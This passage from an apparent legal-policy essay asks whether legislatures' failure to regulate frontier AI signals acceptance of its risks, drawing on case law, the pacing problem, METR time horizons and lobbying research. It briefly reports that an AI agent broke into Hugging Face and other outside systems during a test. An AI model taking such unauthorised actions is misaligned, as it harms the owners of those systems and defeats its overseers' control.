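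A majority of the Court eventually adopted Scalia's objection. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Court considered whether investors could sue people who helped with a securities fraud as well as those who committed it. Lower courts had allowed such suits for decades, and Congress had amended the securities laws without stopping them, but the Court refused to infer approval. As Himebaugh quotes it, the majority wrote that it is "impossible to assert with any degree of assurance" that a failure to act represents approval. It took those words from a 1989 majority opinion, which had taken them from Scalia's 1987 dissent. The evidence of approval was stronger in *Bob Jones*, where Congress had enacted a related provision and its committees had endorsed the IRS's rule, but the Court's attitude had also changed.

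State courts need not share that attitude. In *Spokane County v. Department of Fish and Wildlife* (2018), Washington's highest court considered whether counties needed a fish-protection permit for bridge work done entirely out of the water. It based its answer on the statute's text but also cited a failed 1993 bill that would have limited the permits to work at or below the water line. Himebaugh objects that such reasoning discourages legislators from introducing bills, because a failed attempt to restrain an agency may strengthen the agency's case. It also rewards legislators who introduce bills they oppose so that the bills will fail. If failed AI bills counted as acceptance of the risks they addressed, a developer's allies could create evidence of acceptance by introducing bills meant to fail.

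### Whose silence it is

Most of the statutes in these cases were old by the time Congress failed to amend them. The Court has repeatedly warned that the views of a later Congress are a hazardous guide to what an earlier one intended. Eskridge asked how silence could be better evidence when even a later committee's express statement about an old statute carries little weight. The Congress that left baseball's antitrust exemption in place in the 1960s had not written the antitrust act of 1890, so its silence could not show what the 1890 Congress meant. This objection does not apply to *Sinclair*, where the same Congress dropped the provision and enacted the statute. Eskridge considered it among the most persuasive of the cases for that reason.

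The objection is weaker against the deference argument. If no statute covers the conduct, there is no earlier legislature to consult, so the current legislature's attitude is the relevant one.

### When legislators knew and deliberated

Eskridge found that when the Court relied on congressional inaction, it usually cited evidence that Congress knew about the question and had deliberated on it. When the Court refused to do so, it usually cited Congress's inattention. For example, in *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), the Court gave no weight to Congress's failure to correct the Department of Agriculture's reading of a milk-pricing statute, because nobody had ever told Congress about that reading.

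Awareness can improve the inference, as an exchange between Eskridge and fellow legal scholar Daniel Farber helps to show. Farber argued that silence makes approval more likely, however many other causes it may have. Eskridge replied with an example of three urns of marbles, using numbers he invented for illustration. A white marble means that Congress leaves an interpretation alone, and a black one means that Congress overturns it.

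| Congress's attitude | White (leaves it alone) | Black (overturns it) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 4 | 0 |
| Disapproves | 2 | 2 |
| Indifferent or unaware | 44 | 6 |

Someone draws one of the 58 marbles at random, and it is white. Only 4 of the 50 white marbles came from the urn for approval, so the probability that Congress approves is 4/50, or 8%. Before the draw it was 4/58, or about 7%. Farber is therefore right that silence is evidence of approval, but on these numbers it raises the probability by only about one percentage point.

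If hearings and debates rule out indifference and ignorance, only the first two rows remain, and the probability of approval given silence rises to 4/6, or about 67%. Most of that increase comes from learning that Congress paid attention, since approval already accounts for half the marbles in those two rows. The rest depends on how often a Congress that disapproves acts. Eskridge assumes that it succeeds half the time. If it succeeded only one time in ten, the probability would fall to 4/7.6, or about 53%, and silence would again add very little. The four-year fight over the 1984 ruling suggests that even a well-informed Congress may be slow to correct something most of its members dislike.

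Eskridge agreed with Scalia that inaction rarely reveals what Congress intended, but he defended many of the Court's decisions on another ground, which he called presumed intent. When Congress leaves courts or agencies to fill in a statute, other people build on their interpretations. Eskridge argued that if an interpretation is authoritative or settled, and people or governments have relied on it, courts should presume it correct until Congress changes it or someone clearly shows that it conflicts with the statute's language and policies. The presumption does not cover a single lower-court decision.

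Under presumed intent, courts are explicitly meant to proceed as if Congress had agreed, whether or not it had. This parallels the claim that a company should be treated as though it had permission. But Eskridge's presumption protects reliance on an existing authoritative interpretation, and a developer that can point only to the lack of a statute has no such interpretation.

### Decisions not to regulate

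The closest judicial analogy to the deference argument comes from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A company facing a state rule or lawsuit sometimes argues that the federal government considered regulating the subject and chose not to, so the states may not regulate it either. Courts must then determine what legal effect a decision not to make a rule has.

In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court considered two Washington State tanker rules that had no federal equivalent. It struck down one and left the other standing, depending on whether federal officials had decided against having such a rule. Washington had banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons from Puget Sound. Federal officials had the power to limit the size of ships there, and had made rules for large tankers passing through one strait, but had not adopted a general ban. The Court treated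 this as a ruling that no such ban was appropriate, and struck down the state's. Washington also required some tankers to have tug escorts. Federal officials had not issued their own tug rule, but had not decided against one either, so the Court left the state's requirement standing.

*Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988) concerned a legislature's decision to stop regulating. Congress imposed petroleum price controls in 1973 and let the president's authority to set them expire in 1981. When Puerto Rico capped petroleum wholesalers' profit margins in 1986, oil companies argued that Congress had replaced federal controls with a federally mandated free market. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without dissent. Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that Congress could create such a market, but only by enacting a text that did so. Speeches in favour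 of free markets were not enough, because "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". He reasoned that if deliberate inaction could always displace state law, there would be preemption without any statute to support it. He allowed an exception where a comprehensive federal scheme intentionally leaves part of its field uncontrolled, because courts can then infer preemption "from inaction joined with action".

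The ruling also had a practical advantage. A lawyer for state energy officials told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that states need to be able to act on their own if Congress is slow to respond to the next crisis. If a legislature's failure to act bound other institutions, they could not respond while it delayed.

*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is the most useful of the three cases because the Coast Guard had plainly studied whether to require propeller guards. In 1988 it asked an advisory council to look into accidents in which boat propellers struck people in the water. After eighteen months, a subcommittee recommended against requiring guards. They might prevent cuts but increase blunt-impact injuries, they slowed boats at higher speeds, and no simple design suited every boat. The Coast Guard agreed in 1990, in a letter that a lawyer at the Supreme Court oral argument called "unpublished".

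Five years later Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat, and the unguarded propeller killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out his case because it treated the Coast Guard's failure to require guards as a ruling that no such requirement was appropriate. Essentially the same reasoning had defeated Washington's ban on large tankers in *Ray*.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the 1990 decision was "undoubtedly intentional and carefully considered", but that it left the law on propeller guards exactly as it had been before the study. The Coast Guard had found only that the available data did not meet the strict criteria for a federal regulation. It had not decided that states should have no rule, and it had not rejected guards as unsafe. A jury could therefore still find that this boat's motor should have had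 one. The federal government had filed a *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, so the manufacturer was attributing to it a policy it did not claim to have.

Together, the three cases require that an authority decided there should be no rule and had the legal power to impose that decision on others. Proof that it considered a rule and did not make it is not enough. The Coast Guard's decision left motors without guards only weakly permitted, in the previous section's sense, and the postponed bill left the release of dangerous models in the same position.

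### Limits of the comparison

The preemption cases do not show that the employee in the cyberattack example should win. In those cases, courts presume that states keep their traditional powers unless Congress clearly intends to displace them. The employee has no such presumption in her favour. Under the at-will doctrine, a court that gave the legislature's silence no meaning might still rule against her.

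The Coast Guard also differs from a legislature because a statute required it to weigh certain factors before regulating. Its refusal might therefore mean only that the evidence fell short of a demanding standard. Legislators can act on whatever evidence they find convincing. If they had examined the same accident data and declined to require guards, it would be somewhat more natural to infer that they found the risk tolerable, although their bill could still have failed for any of the reasons on Scalia's list.

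All these decisions also depended on the particular statutes involved. A Federalist Society commentary, *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, cautioned that the next preemption case would involve a different product and a different statute, so the ruling might not settle it. No statute covers much of what frontier AI companies do, so courts have no text to interpret in light of legislative silence and no settled interpretation that legislators could have accepted.

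A defender of the deference argument has a further argument where a statute on frontier AI exists. California's SB 53 imposes duties of honesty and disclosure on developers but does not require a licence before a release. The defender could argue, by analogy with the exception in *Isla Petroleum*, that legislators who regulated the subject without requiring a licence intended to leave releases to the companies. He would have to show that they meant the Act to be a comprehensive scheme, and that they left licensing out because they thought it unnecessary, not because they lacked the votes or had postponed the question.

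## Silence because technology moves faster than law

In most of these cases, judges looked for evidence that legislators had known about a question and deliberated on it. If a technology changes every few months, legislators may never have had the chance to do either. The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the institutions that make law about it.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was developing faster and faster while the legal system was getting slower. Gridlock holds up legislation, and court cases can take years. Agency rulemaking has ossified because procedural requirements and the threat of lawsuits discourage agencies from making new rules or revising old ones. As a result, outdated rules govern some problems, and nobody effectively oversees others.

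Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, blamed similar causes, including the complexity of new technology, the near-permanence of regulations and the fragmentation of society. He concluded that lawmakers were unlikely to govern technological change by traditional means. He recommended soft law (guidelines, standards and other arrangements that courts do not enforce) as a second-best option. So a person can accept the pacing problem without wanting more legislation.

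Outdated rules raise a related difficulty for the deference argument, although they are not legislative silence. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, pointed out that technology can change the facts that justify a legal rule. For example, a hypothetical 1990 statute that let companies sell any software may have been justified because a faulty program then harmed mainly the customer who bought it. That reason does not apply to a model that can attack a power grid.

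### From slow lawmaking to a missing judgment

The pacing problem only describes how legal institutions work. A critic of the deference argument can build on it in three steps:

1. A legislature's failure to forbid some conduct reflects a judgment about that conduct only if legislators had a real opportunity to judge it.
2. The conduct is newer than their last real opportunity.
3. So their failure to forbid it reflects no judgment.

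If this argument is sound, it refutes the claim that legislators decided to accept the risk, but not the other version of the deference argument, which says a court should proceed as if they had.

The argument depends on what counts as a real opportunity. Legislators need at least an occasion to vote. The Texas Legislature holds its regular session in the first half of odd-numbered years, so if a capability first appears in July of such a year, legislators must wait about eighteen months to respond unless the governor calls a special session. Legislators also need some understanding of what they are voting on. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that US Senate staff may use three AI chat services but none of the more capable tools that carry out tasks on their own, such as Codex and Claude Code. This restriction probably makes the technology harder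 to judge. But it is a poor excuse for a legislature that has had years to look into the subject, because senators can still question experts and the restriction is the Senate's own security policy.

The argument also depends on how one describes the conduct. Legislators have had centuries to consider "selling dangerous products", but no legislature could ever have judged "releasing this particular model", because every release is new. Friedman's point suggests a workable middle course, which is to treat a capability as new if it changes the reasons for or against allowing the conduct. Writing slightly better emails than the last model does not change those reasons, but letting an unskilled person attack a hospital's computers does, because legislators who were content with earlier models may have been relying on the attacker's lack of skill.

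Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) argues that technology cannot outrun society because people adopt new things only as fast as they can adapt to them, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson to that effect. This is plausible for a technology whose effects depend on wide adoption, such as the smartphone, but much less so for the cyberattack model. An attacker can use it without waiting for society to adapt, and a hospital can be a victim even if nobody who works there has ever used AI.

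### Napster and its successors

Bullock and Arnold use Napster to show how far the law can lag behind technology. The service, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. By the time courts had settled whether it was illegal, other companies had started services that used slightly different technology. Lower courts found these legal, and the Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005.

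Napster kept a central index of the songs its users were offering, while successors such as Grokster did not. Without an index, a company knew less about what its users were copying and had less control over it, and the lower courts thought this mattered. The engineers had changed the facts on which the earlier ruling depended, so the courts had to consider the question again.

Suppose an engineer at one of the later services had reported her employer in 2004. Under an illegality requirement, she would have needed a reasonable belief that the company was breaking the law. The company could have answered that federal judges had found the service lawful. The Supreme Court's decision a year later would have supported her, but by then she might have lost her job and her claim.

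Napster is an imperfect example of legislative silence, because Congress had written a copyright statute and the dispute was about how it applied. The courts were the slow institution. But the case does show that it is unsafe to infer acceptance from the lack of a specific ban. In 2005, the Supreme Court held that a file-sharing company could be liable under existing copyright law. From 1999 until that ruling, someone could have concluded that Congress was content with file-sharing services because it had passed no law against them.

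The stakes were also different. A record company that wins its case after six years can still collect damages, but a ruling that late does little for the patients of a hospital shut down by a cyberattack. It is therefore more important for officials to learn of such a danger early.

### An eighteen-month bill and METR's time horizons

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if the company had broken no law. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, LegisLetter's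 bill-tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026), still listed the referral as the latest action.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the House version had not had a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Grassley tried in September to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Legal 500 notes that the bill was still pending in November, eighteen months after he introduced it.

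One can compare this timetable with a measure published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in four hours.

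In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released three months after Grassley introduced his bill. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than four times as long. Neither committee acted on the whistleblower bill during those months.

Uncertainty in METR's estimates limits the comparison. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in a March 2026 correction, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them. The horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model may get much better at long programming tasks without becoming more useful to an attacker, and a short task may be enough to cause serious harm.

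In June 2025, a month after Grassley introduced the bill, Bullock and Arnold used a hypothetical model that could carry out cyberattacks to argue for passing it. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, and also got into other outside systems.

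Both comparisons show that members who vote on AI in late 2026 face different systems from those of May 2025, but not that the speed of the technology delayed the bill. The bill lists no capabilities and sets no thresholds, so a new model does not make its text obsolete. If AI progress had stopped on the day Grassley introduced the bill, the committees would have had the same text and the same reasons to act or not to act on it, so most of the delay must have other causes.

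### General law already covers new conduct

Many lawyers doubt that new technology leaves the law silent. Bennett Moses wrote in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that all conduct is subject to law, whether or not it involves technology, and that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. She thought most new technologies do not require the law to catch up. In a later article she recalled Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

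On this view, AI developers are already subject to a good deal of law. A developer that lies to investors may commit fraud. A company may be liable for negligence if it releases a product without reasonable care and someone is injured, and under product liability law it may have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product. *The value of waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also cites the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the general tools of the common law are better than new statutes. It says that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and soon proves brittle.

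This is a strong objection to the claim that frontier AI companies operate in a legal vacuum, but it partly undermines the deference argument it is meant to defend. If carelessly releasing a dangerous model is already negligence, the legislature has not accepted careless releases. The defender cannot claim both that the law is silent and therefore permits the release, and that existing law already covers it.

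He may choose the second and conclude that an illegality requirement is enough, since an employee can report negligence or fraud. This often works for fraud, because a false statement to investors can be unlawful as soon as the company makes it. But a negligence claim requires an injury, so before the attack, when a warning would be most useful, there may be no completed wrong to report, however reckless the release.

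It can also be hard to predict how general law will apply. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes how Illinois courts dealt with railways that had killed or injured livestock. In one case the state's highest court treated the line as a public thoroughfare, which helped the railway argue that it had no duty to build a fence. A later court took the opposite view, and the railway won again. Courts have similarly had to ask whether software is a product or a service, and the answer can determine whether a person injured by a faulty medical program must prove negligence. General law covered all of these disputes, but the farmers and patients could not have known the result in advance.

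AEI's article favours waiting before passing AI bills but acknowledges that waiting means regulatory uncertainty for companies using the technology. An employee who must predict whether a court will consider her report protected faces the same uncertainty, usually without a legal department to advise her.

The objection is stronger if legislators know about negligence law and have deliberately left new technologies to it, as some legislatures may have. But as with the understaffed hospitals, leaving victims to sue does not mean they want the danger kept quiet until someone sues.

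### Disputes about values

Complaints that the law has fallen behind may also misdescribe the problem. Bennett Moses criticises the usual metaphor of a race because it treats law and technology as things that advance along a measurable course. In its place she distinguishes four reasons why people call for legal change after a technological one:

- The new conduct may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it.
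- Nobody may be sure how existing rules apply to it.
- Existing rules may cover conduct they should not, or miss conduct they should cover.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Calls for special laws often involve a conflict between what a technology makes possible and what people value. Bennett Moses notes that if a government does not respond to such a conflict, people may say the law is out of date. These critics may simply have lost the argument about whether to act.

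*Davis v. Davis*, which she also discusses, shows why time may not help. A divorcing couple in Tennessee disagreed about what should happen to their frozen embryos. The trial judge held that human life begins at conception and awarded custody to the wife. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property and balanced the two parties' interests. In vitro fertilisation raised the question, but the judges disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and would have disagreed just as much if the technology had been a century old.

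One test of whether technology outpaced the law is whether the legislature would have acted if the technology had stood still. The usual historical examples of lag do not all pass this test. *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), by the whistleblower lawyer Poppy Alexander, mentions the transcontinental railroad, which was finished in 1869, nearly eighteen years before Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. Congress had subsidised the line, so its members almost certainly knew about it, and trains changed slowly enough for someone to draft a bill. Napster's successors fit the pacing problem better, because their technical differences reopened a question that the courts had just settled.

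Frontier AI involves both fast-moving technology and political disagreement. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, reports that members of Congress disagree about AI even within their own parties. Some of that disagreement is about how much risk to accept for faster progress, and it would remain if the technology moved more slowly. The objection is therefore right that pace does not explain all of Congress's silence. But it does little to support the deference argument, because members who disagree about how much risk is acceptable have not agreed to accept the present level.

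Bennett Moses accepts that the pacing problem is partly real. A careful drafter can reduce ordinary vagueness, for example by stating whether a ban on vehicles in a park includes bicycles, but cannot draft for a distinction that does not yet exist. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" seemed clear. Once doctors could implant one woman's egg in another, "the mother" could mean either woman. The earlier legislators' silence about such cases reflects no judgment, because they could not have had the cases in mind.

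### Legislatures that moved quickly

A defender can also point out that legislatures act fast when they want to. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Senate fast-tracked the DEFIANCE Act and passed it unanimously that month, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, and two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. If Congress can move this fast, its silence on other AI risks looks more like a choice.

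These examples prove less than they seem to. The Senate had already passed a version of the DEFIANCE Act in 2024, so it had a text ready, and in 2026 the bill still needed to pass the House. Few people were willing to defend the conduct it addressed. Warner introduced a bill, which one member can do without anyone else's agreement. The examples do show that the technology does not determine how fast Congress acts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page draft on AI that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into eleven bills to match the committees' jurisdictions, which Congress itself set and can change, and one of them called the result "a frustratingly slow process".

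California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models, and their legislators faced the same technology in the same years as Congress. The pace of the technology alone therefore cannot explain why Congress has no such law, though it may explain some of the gaps in the state laws. For example, SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, and this requirement is less likely to become outdated when a new capability appears than a list of forbidden capabilities would be. Someone who interprets silence as permission can still argue, by analogy with *Isla Petroleum*, that these states deliberately left releases unregulated, but must show this from each state's record.

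### No time to consider, or drafts overtaken

People who invoke the pacing problem often confuse two claims. One is that legislators had no time to consider the risk. The other is that they considered it, but each draft was out of date before they could pass it.

If legislators had no time to act, their silence is no evidence of whether they accept the risk. In Eskridge's urn example, it would be like a marble from the urn for legislators who were unaware. This version of the argument defeats the historical claim completely, but it applies only for a short time. That time would include the first months after a company discovers a capability that nobody outside it had expected, and perhaps longer in a state whose legislature is not in session.

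If technology overtook their drafts, legislators had a chance to judge the general risk, and the defender can ask why they did not pass a rough rule and improve it later. They evidently found having no rule tolerable compared with having a flawed one. That is a kind of judgment, and it supports the deference argument more than complete inattention does. But the drafts are also evidence that some members wanted to restrict the conduct. And the more often drafts expire before they pass, the less we can infer from a failure to act, as in the urn example.

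Anyone who makes the second claim should show that the technology overtook the draft. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems, but only those that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that the company offers to others. If developers learned to train an equally capable system for $20 million, the bill would miss it, and it would be fair to say that the technology had outrun the text. But Broadband Breakfast points to a different weakness. The bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so if the text misses such a breach, the cause is the drafting rather than a change in technology.

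The FRONTIER Act is a House bill that would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the two lawmakers who introduced the bill was reworking it four months later. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. That change may be an attempt to keep up with the technology. But the new version would also change how far the bill displaces state law, which is a political dispute unrelated to the pace of technology.

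### How the argument fades

Every hearing, draft and public incident makes it harder to claim that legislators had no opportunity to act on frontier AI. That claim was reasonable for most legislatures in early 2023, but it was no longer true of Congress by the end of 2026. A House task force of 24 members had studied AI in the previous Congress, the House Science Committee had approved bills, and members had founded a caucus partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Alexander had already written in June 2025 that it "isn't as if Congress doesn't know the stakes".

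A critic can answer that legislators need new time to consider each new capability. Years of hearings on chatbots that give false answers do not show what members think of a model that can break into a hospital's network. This is correct for a capability that changes the reasons for or against allowing a release, but legislators do not have to start from the beginning each time. Those who have watched several such capabilities arrive know that more will come. They cannot judge the risk of a model that does not exist yet, but they can decide what should happen when someone discovers that it is dangerous.

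Whistleblower protection is one way to do that. Alexander describes how Colorado protected workers who raised safety concerns during the Covid-19 pandemic, reasoning that specific rules could not keep up with the emergency. The state's legislators later considered a similar bill for AI workers, but it did not advance. Alexander supports such laws but warns against making individual employees a substitute for regulation. A law that protects workers who report dangers does not need to name those dangers, so legislators can write it before they understand the next model. After several years of hearings, the speed of the technology can hardly explain why a legislature has not decided whether employees may report a new capability, though it can still explain why there is no rule about the capability itself.

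## Silence because of lobbying and control of the agenda

Legislators who have time to consider a risk may still never vote on it, because people who benefit from the present rules keep it off the agenda. If that is why no statute covers much of what frontier AI companies do, the silence reflects what the companies wanted rather than what the legislature accepted. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to prove such a claim. They face the same difficulty as the courts, because the absence of a decision usually leaves no record.

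### Power over what comes up for decision

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way on important city decisions. Different groups prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method missed the power people exercise when they sustain values and procedures that keep an unwelcome issue out of public debate. If they succeed completely, nobody makes a decision on the issue, so a researcher who studies only decisions would not detect their power.

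In New Haven, a citizens' commission that included leading businessmen advised the mayor, Richard Lee, on rebuilding the city, and it never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would object to. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee directly, defended Dahl in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). He pointed out that by 1966 New Haven scored $790 per resident on a measure of federal renewal grants, against an average of about $54 across cities. This suggests that Lee was not timid, but it proves little if the businessmen also wanted a large programme.

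Under the definition Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, nondecision-making occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or instruments of force prevent grievances "from developing into full-fledged issues which call for decisions". They distinguished this from deciding not to act, so the Coast Guard's refusal to require propeller guards was a decision in their sense.

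Their example came from a study of a small town with the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every question unanimously and that people without professional training held the leading posts. So they chose to keep quiet, and nobody else ever made a decision about their complaints.

OpenAI's old exit terms could have had a similar effect without any lobbying, since lawmakers cannot respond to a complaint that a departing employee is afraid to make.

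By late 2026, frontier AI as a whole no longer fitted the 1963 definition of nondecision-making, because members of Congress had introduced bills and held hearings on it. Bachrach and Baratz expected that when a suppressed issue reached the agenda, its opponents would consciously use the established rules and values against the people who had raised it, which is a conflict over a decision and leaves evidence.

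### Whether every defeat is a nondecision

Bachrach and Baratz widened the concept of a nondecision in their book *Power and Poverty* (1970). Under the new definition, which Wolfinger quotes, a nondecision is any decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the values or interests of the person making it, whether the challenge is already open or still latent. This made nondecisions easier to observe, because each one was an action. But Wolfinger objected that, under this definition, the decision-maker would commit a nondecision every time he won.

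He found support for this complaint in the book's own research on Baltimore, which counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. It even counted the main business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that this deepened the division between middle-class and militant black residents. If a researcher can count opposite actions as nondecisions, the label does little to identify who is suppressing what.

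The same problem would arise with AI bills. Under the 1970 definition, even the hypothetical legislature that voted down a prohibition 55 to 45 could have made a nondecision, because its majority thwarted a challenge to its own values. A critic of the deference argument who used the word this way could dismiss any defeat as a nondecision, even one that followed a full debate. It is better to reserve the term for issues that never reach the point of decision. It would then cover the committee chair who refuses to schedule a bill with sixty supporters, but not the majority that votes a bill down.

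Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept of nondecisions mixed up two things. One is covert control, in which somebody deliberately suppresses an issue, as when a lobbyist quietly persuades a committee chair to shelve a bill. The other is what the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the mobilisation of bias, in which the rules and values of a political system favour some issues over others, whether or not anyone intends it. The Senate's rule that one objection defeats a request for unanimous consent is an example, because it obstructs bills on every subject.

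Covert control and bias both weaken the claim that legislators decided to accept a risk. If a company arranged the silence, it reflects the company's preference, whereas silence produced by the rules may not reflect anyone's view of AI.

Critics also asked how anyone could study an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz conceded in 1963 that a nondecision is invisible, but thought that a researcher could observe the grievance and the bias that suppressed it. Wolfinger considered the necessary data hard or impossible to collect. He noted that *Power and Poverty* itself describes interviews as unlikely to reveal much, because people may not know that a nondecision has taken place or may want to hide it.

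In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to Debnam, Bachrach and Baratz accused him of contradicting himself by claiming both that ordinary research on decisions could detect these acts and that nobody could observe them. They also admitted that they had defined people's interests by what those people thought they wanted, which made it hard to analyse a community in which nobody dissented even privately. That weakness matters less for frontier AI, because the signatories of the Right to Warn letter stated their grievance in public.

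### Crenson's comparison of cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. He tried to meet the objection about non-events by comparing cities. If two cities are about equally polluted and only one acts, the other's inaction needs an explanation, which a researcher can look for in the differences between them.

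East Chicago and Gary are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted a pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, while East Chicago had several. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had openly fought regulation. He argued that its reputation for power was enough to deter people who might have raised the issue, because they expected the company to oppose them. He also compared 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

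Debnam praised the study's ingenuity but objected that it reduced cities to statistics and so lost sight of them as communities. The study's reliance on reputation is a more serious weakness. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle in which most of the businessmen with the greatest reputation for power favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. Gary's inaction may also have partly reflected its residents' own judgment that steel jobs mattered more than clean air.

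One could apply Crenson's method to the American states. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so if the industry's power kept regulation off the agenda, California should have been among the states least likely to legislate. Instead, it was one of the three that passed a safety law for frontier models. This counts against the simple theory that legislatures stay silent wherever the industry is strong, but it does not show that the companies lacked influence. California's legislators probably hear more about AI than most, and companies may still shape a law that they cannot stop.

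### Policy drift

Interest groups can benefit from legislative inaction by keeping new issues off the agenda or by stopping legislators from updating an old law. In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a law's effects change without any vote because circumstances change and its rules do not. The federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and buys less each year because it does not rise with prices. Employers who prefer a lower minimum can get one in real terms by preventing an increase, without having to persuade Congress to cut it.

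People who benefit from drift have a considerable advantage, because a federal bill to update the law has to pass every stage and opponents can stop it at any of them.

Drift and the pacing problem have different causes. In a later chapter with Paul Pierson and Kathleen Thelen, Hacker reserved the term drift for rules that people deliberately hold in place while circumstances change. An old rule alone is therefore not evidence of drift. Someone who alleges drift has to show that people knew the rule no longer fit circumstances, proposed to correct it and met opposition.

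The illegality requirement could be subject to drift. A statute like California's protects warnings about most serious dangers at a company if other laws already prohibit the conduct that causes them. If the company then develops a product whose main dangers no law addresses, the statute protects a smaller share of the warnings that matter, even though no legislator has voted to reduce the protection. The statute's unchanged wording does not show that the legislature decided to exclude those warnings.

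### How often money wins

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest systematic study of lobbying in Washington, suggests caution about blaming money for a bill's failure. To avoid the usual reliance on scandals and famous battles, the researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which issue they had worked on last. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid paid for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

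After the first two-year Congress, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After the second, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

The researchers sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. They checked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
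|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies, such as committee leaders | 55 | 56% |
| Lobbying expenditure | 64 | 52% |
| Financial resources of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level allies, such as party leaders or the White House | 31 | 45% |

None of these results is statistically different from an even chance. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

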